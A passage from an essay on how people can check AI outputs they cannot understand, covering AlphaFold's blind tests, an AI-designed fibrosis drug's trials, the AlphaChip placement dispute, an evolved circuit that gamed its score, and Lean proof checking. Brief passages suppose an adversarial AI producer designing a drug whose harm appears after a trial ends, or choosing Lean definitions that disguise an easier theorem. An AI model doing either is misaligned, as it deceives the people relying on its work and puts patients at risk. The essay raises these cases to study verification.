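A chess player finds out when the game ends whether following the engine helped, but a biologist who downloads a predicted protein structure has only a file of coordinates, and she may plan months of experiments around it before anything goes wrong. Yudkowsky was right in 2012 that people can't confirm such a prediction for themselves, if confirming means reading it. Laboratories can test it, because they can determine a protein's structure by experiment, as they did for decades before AlphaFold existed. However, few of the published predictions have been tested individually.

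### What AlphaFold takes in and gives out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the program that made it routine to predict how such a chain folds. According to *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*, AlphaFold takes the protein's sequence and similar sequences from related proteins, and outputs a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT.

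*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that the related sequences matter because some amino acids evolve together. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to survive only if the other changes to match. Amino acids that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. The network combines these hints with patterns it learned from known structures.

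A typical protein has far too many possible configurations to search one by one (Manyika 2026, *Introductory Notes*), so a reader can't redo the prediction by eye or show that the predicted shape is better than all the others. Mistakes can also be hard to see. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 predictions with X-ray data. The predictions followed the usual rules of protein geometry slightly better than the experimental structures did. About 98 per cent of their amino acids had favourable backbone angles, against 97 per cent in the experimental structures, and only 0.2 per cent had unusual side-chain arrangements, against 1.5 per cent. (A side chain is the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the backbone.) Yet where the two disagreed, the experimental structures fitted the X-ray data much better, so a careful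 reader who judged by geometry could easily have preferred the wrong structure.

### A blind test every two years

The main public test is a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which began in 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they are about to publish. The organizers release only the sequences, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratories' results. The groups can't copy the results because they haven't been published yet.

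This also addresses the worry that a producer might behave differently when it recognizes a test. AlphaFold processes a CASP sequence like any other. The people who enter, however, know they are in a contest and try harder than an ordinary user would. In the 2024 round, the best groups clearly beat AlphaFold's default predictions of complexes (several molecules bound together), partly by generating huge numbers of candidates and choosing among them, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. A biologist who uses the default prediction shouldn't assume it is as good as the winner's.

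When AlphaFold 2 entered the contest in 2020, the median score for the best prediction of each single protein rose above 90, on a scale where 100 means that the predicted backbone matches the experimental one. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no further gain in 2024, when 110 groups sent in more than 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. They think that predictions of most single proteins now agree with experiment about as closely as the experiments' own uncertainty allows. For three targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures, so good predictions can also help people find mistakes in the experiments used to test them.

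Predictors did much less well on other tasks in 2024. The first row below comes from the CASP16 monomer assessment, the second from the assessment of complexes, and the rest from Kryshtafovych and colleagues:

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Overall fold of a single protein unit | No fold missed |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups reached high accuracy on slightly more than half |
| Position of a small molecule on a protein | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions accurate enough for a chemist choosing what to make next |
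| How tightly the small molecule binds | Roughly 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50 |
| RNA with no known relative | Almost all poor |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Partial success on five targets out of ten |

For the 2026 round, CASP's organizers picked categories where predictors had been failing, including antibodies bound to their targets, large proteins, and proteins with few known relatives (CASP, 2026). Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as the results came out on 30 November, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several predictors side by side and selects among their candidates. A drug designer needs to know the winner's error as well as its rank, because a ranking only shows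 who was closest. In 2024, the group with the best results on antibodies still did poorly on three of eight targets.

CASP has ties to Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program it tests. DeepMind's John Jumper sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), the news outlet STAT reported in July 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep the contest going for about 12 months. The risk of bias seems small, because dozens of outside laboratories supply the answers and CASP bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge. The organizers could perhaps choose categories that suit DeepMind, but they have been choosing the ones that AlphaFold is worst at.

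### How a tested sample supports the rest

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, before AlphaFold, decades of experiments had produced structures covering only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, and Manyika, a senior executive at Google, says that over 3.3 million scientists have used them. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a far larger atlas made with the program ESMFold2. Laboratories will never test most of these predictions individually.

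Users of an untested prediction rely on how well earlier predictions matched laboratory results. That record is a good guide to the extent that the tested proteins resemble theirs. Confidence scores help because users can check how accurate tested predictions with similar scores were.

Terwilliger and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison. They took all the protein structures that crystallographers had solved by one method and deposited during a six-month period, and kept the 102 with the clearest data. They considered the use of that method a sign that a protein was fairly challenging. For each protein, they computed a map of where the electrons are without consulting the deposited structure. They used AlphaFold to help build the maps, so any bias should have been in AlphaFold's favour. The table gives the distance between predicted and experimental positions in ångströms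 (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| Confidence score | Median error | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Some disagreement between structures of the same protein is normal because proteins flex. When two laboratories crystallize the same protein in different arrangements, the median difference between their structures is 0.3 Å, and 5 per cent of amino acids differ by more than 2 Å. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions have errors about twice as large.

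A sample's overall error rate can mislead when it is applied to predictions with a different mix of scores. In this sample, 86 per cent of amino acids scored above 90, so only about 13 per cent of all of them were off by more than 2 Å. In AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, just 36 per cent of amino acids score above 90, and 42 per cent score below 70. If each score band had the same error rate as in the sample, a little over 40 per cent of these amino acids would be off by more than 2 Å. This estimate is rough, partly because the sample contained few low scores, but it is about three times the 13 per cent that someone would assume by ignoring the scores.

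Whether such errors matter depends on how the prediction is used. A biologist who wants to know which distant relatives a protein has can tolerate an error of 1 Å, while a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket may not. The chemist also needs the side chains to be right, because they line the pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues found that between 7 and 20 per cent of the side chains with scores of at least 70 were probably wrong. The error rate was no lower among the parts that biologists cared about most. Of 733 amino acids that the original papers had mentioned by name, 53 (7 per cent) clearly conflicted with the data.

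### A producer that grades its own work

AlphaFold produces the confidence score itself, so the score isn't an independent test. People can use it sensibly because others have compared it with experiments and found it fairly reliable. In DeepMind's own analysis, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with measured accuracy and was not generally too high or too low.

In the 2024 contest, organizers gave groups about 8,040 candidate structures for each of many proteins and asked them to pick the most accurate. Choosing by AlphaFold 2's own scores typically gave a structure about 0.02 less accurate than the best candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best methods that didn't use those scores fell about 0.05 short. AlphaFold 2's scores were therefore a better guide to the accuracy of its structures than outside methods were. This doesn't justify letting companies audit themselves, because a company,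 unlike AlphaFold, can benefit from a flattering result.

Researchers can recalibrate raw scores that are hard to interpret. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) convert scores for the surfaces where two proteins meet into the probability that the predicted contact is good enough to pass a set threshold. If the method works, about 80 per cent of the predictions it rates at 80 per cent should pass. Calibration requires experimental structures, so even the improved score depends on laboratories.

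General-purpose models are now attempting the same task without this advantage. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so a biologist would have little reason to believe such an agent's claim that a particular structure was reliable.

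### Where the sample stops helping

Crystallography works on molecules that hold still in a crystal, so the proteins in these tests are not a random selection. Many protein regions, which biologists call disordered, never settle into one shape. AlphaFold has to output coordinates for them anyway, so someone who ignores the scores will see a definite structure where the protein has none. A low score often marks a disordered region, which is useful information about the protein, but it can also mean that AlphaFold has failed on a region that does have a definite structure.

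The program also relies on amino acids that evolved together, but those in an antibody and the virus it attacks usually did not, which is probably why predictors struggle with antibodies. Large proteins tend to be harder to predict too. In 2024 even the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 protein units, and only three of these came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

AlphaFold 2 also leaves out anything attached to the protein, including drugs and metal ions, although these can change its shape. AlphaFold 3 predicts how small molecules attach. However, its fairly good results in 2024 came mostly from well-known drug targets, and the public archive already held structures with fragments similar to many of the compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which such methods became dramatically less accurate for new combinations of protein and small molecule.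 Drug designers are usually most interested in these combinations.

Sometimes a prediction gets the details wrong. For one RNA molecule in the 2024 contest, the closest prediction missed all six of the unusual pairings found by experiment and added one that wasn't found. Protein predictions can have the same problem even where confidence is high. Terwilliger and colleagues show a stretch of six amino acids, all scoring above 90, that fits the X-ray data badly. A user can't detect such an error from the score or from good average accuracy across other high-scoring proteins. She has to test that part of that protein, as Terwilliger and colleagues recommend for any detail that matters.

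Some uses of a predicted structure also test it. X-ray measurements don't capture all the information crystallographers need, but they can recover the rest by starting from a model close to the real structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports many cases where an AlphaFold prediction worked as the starting model, including some where every known structure had failed. If the prediction is too far from the real structure, the method generally fails and the crystallographer loses some time.

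### From a molecule on a screen to patients

The stakes are higher when the AI's output is a drug for people to take. Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and is often fatal. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the AI worked from the structure of part of TNIK and designed molecules to bond with one amino acid and fill a deep pocket nearby.

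Nobody could tell from the molecule's formula whether it would help patients or damage their livers. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that researchers first gave it to animals, where it reduced scarring in several organs. A phase 1 trial then tested its safety in 78 healthy people, and a separate trial in China gave similar results. Each stage exposed relatively few people, and the researchers could have stopped at any of them.

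Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, describe the next stage, a phase 2a trial in 71 patients. They came from 22 centres, according to Peking Union Medical College Hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Chance decided who got the drug and who got a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Treatment lasted 12 weeks. The main question was how many patients would have at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem that appeared during treatment:

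| Group | Patients | With at least one adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (71%) |

Serious events that doctors attributed to the treatment were rare in every group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping.

The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 ml in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group. The rise is encouraging because the disease normally reduces this volume, but the groups were tiny. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. By a rough calculation from those intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from just below zero to nearly 250 ml. Xu and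 colleagues conclude that the drug deserves larger and longer trials.

On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial, which it describes as the first for a drug designed with generative AI. Two days earlier, in *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026), the company had publicized a different result, based on six "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from their proteins. A better reading on these clocks isn't a benefit that a patient would notice, and it is weak evidence that people with the disease will live longer.

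Insilico stands to make a great deal of money if rentosertib works, and its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, co-wrote the phase 2a paper. So the people running the trial were not independent of the people behind the drug. Blinding limits how much this could bias the result, since a doctor who doesn't know who got the placebo can't favour the drug when recording side effects. The result also didn't depend on the AI, because the patients' lungs would have responded the same way if a chemist had found the molecule by accident.

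A doctor can therefore prescribe a drug without understanding its design, if the drug first passed an independent test that would have revealed the harms she cares about. The unverifiable-plan argument leaves out this possibility. Doctors who prescribed rentosertib after a good phase 3 trial would be trusting the trial far more than the AI.

### What a twelve-week trial can miss

The proviso about harms is hard to satisfy. Only 54 people took rentosertib in the phase 2a trial. If none of them had a particular side effect, the 95 per cent upper bound on its frequency would still be about 5.4 per cent. A reaction that kills one patient in 1,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of not appearing in a group that size. Researchers would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. Even then, they might not recognize it as a reaction to the drug, because patients often fall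 ill during a trial for other reasons. In this one, 71 per cent of the placebo group had some medical problem.

A 12-week trial will miss a cancer that a drug causes after five years, whether it enrols 71 people or 71,000. Trials can also miss harms to people who weren't in them, such as patients with other illnesses or unusual combinations of medicines. So regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. By then people are already relying on it, so the reports are a track record rather than a test. Society accepts this because the harm builds up patient by patient and regulators can withdraw the drug.

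Staged trials work as well as they do partly because drug candidates aren't chosen to evade them. The AI that generated rentosertib selected for blocking TNIK and for the properties of a usable drug. The molecule may have a delayed side effect, but only by bad luck. An adversarial producer that knew the trial would last 12 weeks could look for a molecule that does its damage in the second year, and that molecule would pass the trial. The length and size of clinical trials are public, and a general-purpose model's training data will have included them.

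## Chip layouts and the checks they pass before manufacture

Engineers are better placed to check a chip layout than doctors are to test a drug. Nobody designed the human body, so a drug trial can miss harms that nobody thought to look for. Before engineers lay out a chip, they write down what it must compute, how fast it must run and how much power it may use, and the manufacturer adds its own requirements. If this specification covers everything that matters, a layout that meets it is fit to manufacture, whether a person or an AI produced it.

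### Where the large blocks go

A modern chip can contain millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and a few hundred macros, which are far larger and usually blocks of memory. The netlist records which components the wires must connect. Every macro needs a position on a rectangular canvas, without overlaps and with enough room left for the cells and wires.

Long wires slow signals down and use more power. Packing the components tightly shortens the wires, but then more wires may need to cross an area than will fit there, which engineers call congestion. Signals must also arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. These aims conflict, and there are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

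Placement programs estimate wire lengths because software chooses the exact routes later. For each connection, they draw the smallest rectangle around the components it joins and add the rectangle's width to its height. If three components sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), measured in millimetres, the rectangle is 3 mm wide and 4 mm high, and the estimate is 7 mm. The programs then add up the estimates for all the connections. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design software, writes in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that this total is a reasonably good guide to the real wire length. Timing is much harder to predict, because it depends on which wires take detours.

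### How AlphaChip searches

Google's placement program, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024, learns by trial and error. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) described an early version a year before the better-known article in *Nature*. That version divides the canvas into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest because they might not fit later. At each step, a neural network chooses a square with enough room for the next macro.

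When all the macros are in place, another program finds rough positions for clusters of standard cells. It treats the connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart. The network receives a score only after this step, and the score is better when the estimated wire length and congestion are lower. Over many attempts, training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to good scores.

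The score is a stand-in for the results engineers care about. Commercial design software can evaluate a layout properly, but this takes many hours, and the network needs hundreds of thousands of attempts. Even at one hour each, 100,000 evaluations in a row would take more than 11 years. Training therefore uses an estimate that takes very little time to compute. Google's researchers also trained the network on earlier chip blocks before applying it to new ones. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or surpassed those of human experts.

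An engineer who opens the layout sees a few hundred rectangles. She can see whether two overlap, but she can't tell by looking whether moving one memory block slightly left would make the chip faster.

### Checks that don't require an explanation

After the macros are in place, other software positions the standard cells, distributes power and the clock signal, and routes the wires. The finished layout has to pass the same checks as a layout made by a person.

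A design-rule check compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's minimum widths and spacings. If two wires are too close, they may merge during manufacture. A second program works out what circuit the shapes form and compares it with the intended circuit diagram to find missing or accidental connections. Timing analysis adds up the delays along the paths a signal can take between one storage element and the next, and reports any path too slow for the clock.

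Engineers also simulate the circuit, feeding inputs to a software model and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. When the factory delivers the chips, test machines send prepared signals through each one and reject those that respond incorrectly. Engineers can run all of these checks without knowing why a memory block is in the corner, and the spacing program would work just as well on a random layout.

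Cheng, Kahng and colleagues provide evidence of this in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They took three open-source processor designs, prepared each for three manufacturing technologies, and had several programs and human experts place the macros. Nearly all the finished layouts passed the design-rule check, whichever method had produced them. The exception was one design in one technology, where every method's layout had some spacing violations because a few connection pins lay under a blocked area.

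Every layout in the comparison failed the timing check because it missed its target clock speed. The BlackParrot processor, for example, had to complete each clock cycle in 1.3 nanoseconds, or about 769 million cycles a second. In the human expert's layout, the slowest signal arrived 97 trillionths of a second late, which limited the processor to about 716 million cycles a second. In AlphaChip's layout, it arrived 230 trillionths late, which lowered the limit to about 654 million. A company could find out that either layout was too slow without understanding it, and then revise the layout or accept a slower chip.

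A design-rule check can examine every shape in a layout, but a simulation tests only the inputs that engineers give it. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, so a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, and Intel eventually offered to replace the chips. The mistake was in the circuit design, so a different layout would not have removed it. Standard tests are designed to find faults, not functions that a hostile designer has hidden.

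Google's own chip engineers wanted AlphaChip to have a track record, as well as layouts that passed the checks, because a failed chip would have been very expensive. They were designing the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's processor for AI, and remained cautious even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures. AlphaChip's inventors recall in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that they "had to work for a long time to build enough trust".

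### Five years of argument about quality

Google sent 10 of AlphaChip's layouts for manufacture in one TPU in August 2020, 15 in another in September 2021, and 25 in a third in October 2022. No one in the dispute denies that layouts like these can work. The disagreement is about whether they are better than layouts produced by older methods. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* implies that they are by calling them "superhuman".

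The most important rival is simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. It starts with some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help and, especially early on, some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's published code on public designs and found that annealing and commercial software both did better.

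In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined their results with those of an unpublished study by a second team at Google. He concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and slower than the last two. He added that no reinforcement-learning method had finished in the top five of an open research contest that year. According to his figures, reported in *Updates Spark Uproar* (Communications of the ACM), Google's code took about 32 hours to place the macros, annealing took 12.5 hours, and a Cadence program took three minutes.

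Markov also criticised the original experiment. The *Nature* article gave results for only five of Google's own chip blocks, which outsiders couldn't obtain, and didn't describe the human designers the program had supposedly beaten. It also reported better timing, although the score used to train the program involved no timing analysis.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the 2023 assessment had tested a crippled version of their method. The researchers had not let the program practise on other chips first, which was like judging a Go program that had never seen a game. The updated assessment tried to meet each objection:

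| Objection to the 2023 assessment | What the updated assessment did |
|---|---|
| No training on earlier chips | Started from the trained network that Google released in August 2024 |
| 26 processes gathering experience, where Google had used 512 | Used 256 and allowed more time |
| 8 graphics processors, where Google had used 16 | Kept 8, citing advice in a later paper from Google |
| Training stopped too early | Ran twice the recommended number of rounds |
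| Old manufacturing technologies | Added designs for a 7-nanometre process |

AlphaChip still came out behind. Annealing produced shorter wiring in seven of the nine combinations of design and technology, and a better score on Google's own training measure in six. Human experts generally did better than AlphaChip on the two larger designs. These are the results for BlackParrot in the oldest of the three technologies, with one graphics processor counted as ten ordinary ones:

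| Method | Total wire length | Delay of the slowest signal (trillionths of a second) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with Google's trained network | 33.2 m | 230 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 230 | 896 |
| Cadence's program | 23.1 m | 144 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | 97 | Not applicable |

AlphaChip did better in some other cases. For a smaller processor in the same technology, the slowest signal in AlphaChip's layout was 88 trillionths of a second late, the same as in the human expert's layout, compared with 126 for annealing and 154 for Cadence. AlphaChip's layouts also had less total delay than annealing's in more than half of the nine comparisons.

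In the updated assessment, Cadence's software evaluated all the layouts, including those by Cadence's own placement program, so it may have favoured that program. Such a bias would not explain why annealing and human experts did well, since they had no connection to Cadence.

Google's evidence on the other side comes from a blind comparison it ran in 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The blinding makes this fairly good evidence about TPU blocks. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the blocks are secret, and licences for commercial design software usually forbid users to publish such results.

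Both sets of results could be correct. Google trained the released network on 20 TPU blocks, so it may be very good at placing TPU blocks and unimpressive at placing other processors. The people who produced the results have interests in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip, and Kahng helped create a rival program. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for a company that sells competing tools and had co-written the unpublished study he relied on. Markov's article repeated allegations of misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the paper and in September 2024 published an addendum rather than a retraction.

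The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Communications of the ACM that other researchers had been unable to verify Google's claims but could not say they were wrong. A year later, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published case in which outsiders had reproduced them.

Researchers have since moved on to other methods without resolving this. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from experts' layouts, since the quality of a layout also depends on things like power delivery. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses models that interpret images and text to guide placement, and *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) returns to a form of evolutionary search.

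The dispute over AlphaChip matters little to the charge that the argument proves too much. If AlphaChip's layouts are no better than those produced by annealing, they are a poor example of superhuman output. But an engineer can't confirm an annealed layout by eye either, and companies manufacture chips laid out by annealing programs. They only need to know whether a layout is good enough, and the checks can show that even while experts disagree about which method is best. Someone who receives an AI's economic plan also wouldn't need proof that it was the best plan available, but she would still need a list of what makes a plan acceptable.

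### When the score leaves something out

AlphaChip's training score shows how a measure can omit something its users want. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for one processor and compared their order by score with their order by final results. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 and 0.09 for two measures of timing, so among layouts that already scored well, a better score was almost no help in predicting speed.

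Goldie and colleagues reply that weak correlations of this kind are common in machine learning, and that another group found a closer match for similar scores. In any case, the engineers don't have to rely on the score, because timing analysis will show that a layout is slow even if its score was good.

### Wireless circuits that look like QR codes

Engineers know what each block in an AlphaChip layout is for because people designed the circuit. But a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton has used AI to design parts of wireless chips that even the group finds hard to understand. The shape of the metal in these parts determines what happens to a radio signal, so designing a part means choosing its shape.

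*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, describes a method for designing wireless chips. A neural network predicts how a metal structure will affect signals, and an evolutionary algorithm generates variations and keeps the promising ones, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*. This takes minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks, Electronics Online reports in *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. Sengupta says of the results in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

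He later compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that the group's prototypes outperformed the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a project that is likely to produce stranger designs, because it extends the idea from one layer of metal to several, where a single component can have 10^324 possible layouts.

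An engineer can connect a prototype to instruments and measure what it does to a signal, and the measurement doesn't depend on the neural network's prediction. But she learns only about the conditions she tests. She knows what each part of a conventional filter contributes, so she can guess what might disrupt it, such as heat or a neighbouring component, but she has less idea what else to measure when the pattern looks random. A circuit could meet a specification written for room temperature and then fail in a hot car, and nobody would have had a particular reason to expect this.

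Specifications can also omit constraints unrelated to physics, such as existing patents. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that evolutionary programs had produced designs that other people had already patented. A company that tested only whether such a circuit worked could be sued for infringement.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search that found a gap in its specification. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal, to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the frequency. He gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in many ways.

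The algorithm built each candidate circuit on the board, measured its output and bred new candidates from the best. Circuits scored higher for a steady frequency close to the target. In early trials, the search could not get started with that score alone, because a random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

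Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were apparently picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted about two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The circuits used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial, although nobody had intended the board to be part of the design.

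Replacing the transistors in one of the successful oscillators with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell disconnected the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because they had come to rely on an electrical path through it. Bird and Layzell found it hard to explain how the oscillators worked, and simulated versions didn't oscillate.

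Layzell's score didn't require a circuit to generate its own signal, or to work with other transistors or in another room. An engineer would have taken these requirements for granted, but the algorithm selected only for what the score measured. The radio was easy to detect once someone examined its output with an oscilloscope. That test was independent in the sense that evolution had not selected the circuits to pass it. Dependence on a plugged-in soldering iron is harder to anticipate, and someone who never unplugged the iron might never have learned that it mattered.

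AlphaChip has much less opportunity to find gaps like these because it only places the macros. It can't alter the circuit diagram or use a computer on the next desk. The factory's rules also keep components far enough apart to behave predictably. Bird and Layzell note that similar constraints would have made their circuits easier to understand but ruled out the unconventional designs they were looking for. The specification for a chip layout is therefore reliable partly because engineers let the placement program do so little that the specification doesn't cover.

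## Proofs, code and security exercises by general-purpose models

Chess engines, AlphaFold and AlphaChip are narrow systems, so their users know in advance what kind of output to expect. A general-purpose model such as Claude can write a mathematical proof, but it can also write a computer virus or a sales pitch. When people accept a proof or a program from such a model, only the task is narrow. Their safety depends largely on how they can check the result, and no field has better checks than mathematics.

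### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

A Lean proof is a file of code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether it is valid. The kernel starts from definitions and a few axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. It checks that every step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. One rule lets a proof conclude "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Suppose a proof has shown that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even. If the next step concludes that 36 is even, the kernel matches it against those two results and accepts it. If the step instead concludes that 36 is divisible by 8, it doesn't follow from those results by any of the rules, and the kernel rejects the proof.

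Many Lean proofs also contain instructions to search for the next steps automatically. The kernel checks whatever steps the search produces, so a faulty search can fail to find a proof, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

An author who hasn't finished a step in a Lean proof can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will treat the step as proved. But Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, and a one-line command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, advises users to check that the list contains nothing beyond three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof's five main theorems depend on those three and no others.

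The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a student, an AI or someone trying to cheat. Nobody needs to trust Claude, even though 17 million lines are too many for anyone to inspect. The third step of the unverifiable-plan argument, that approval amounts to trusting the producer, is therefore false for a proof that the kernel accepts.

### The statement still needs a human reader

The kernel checks the proof only against the statement in the file, which may not be the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the file is false.

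That mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel should reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is too easy to prove would be worse. Suppose the file's statement were only that, for every n from 3 upwards, there are some positive a, b and c for which the equation fails. Setting all three to 1 proves this, since 1 + 1 is not 1. The kernel would accept the proof, and someone who read only the file's title would think that Fermat's Last Theorem had a one-line proof.

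The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities write that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

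Other statements are much harder to read. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions in addition to Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To check its statement, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

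The post argues that the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if the definitions contain only honest mistakes, since a wrong entry would probably make the classification false and so impossible to prove. The proof is much weaker evidence if the producer is adversarial, because the producer could choose definitions that make an easier theorem look like the famous one.

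People also need to check that the statement matches the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. The code is still valuable for what it covers. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

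### A proof that might attack its checker

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Users who follow this advice treat the AI as adversarial whether or not it is, so they don't have to find out whether it is strategically aware.

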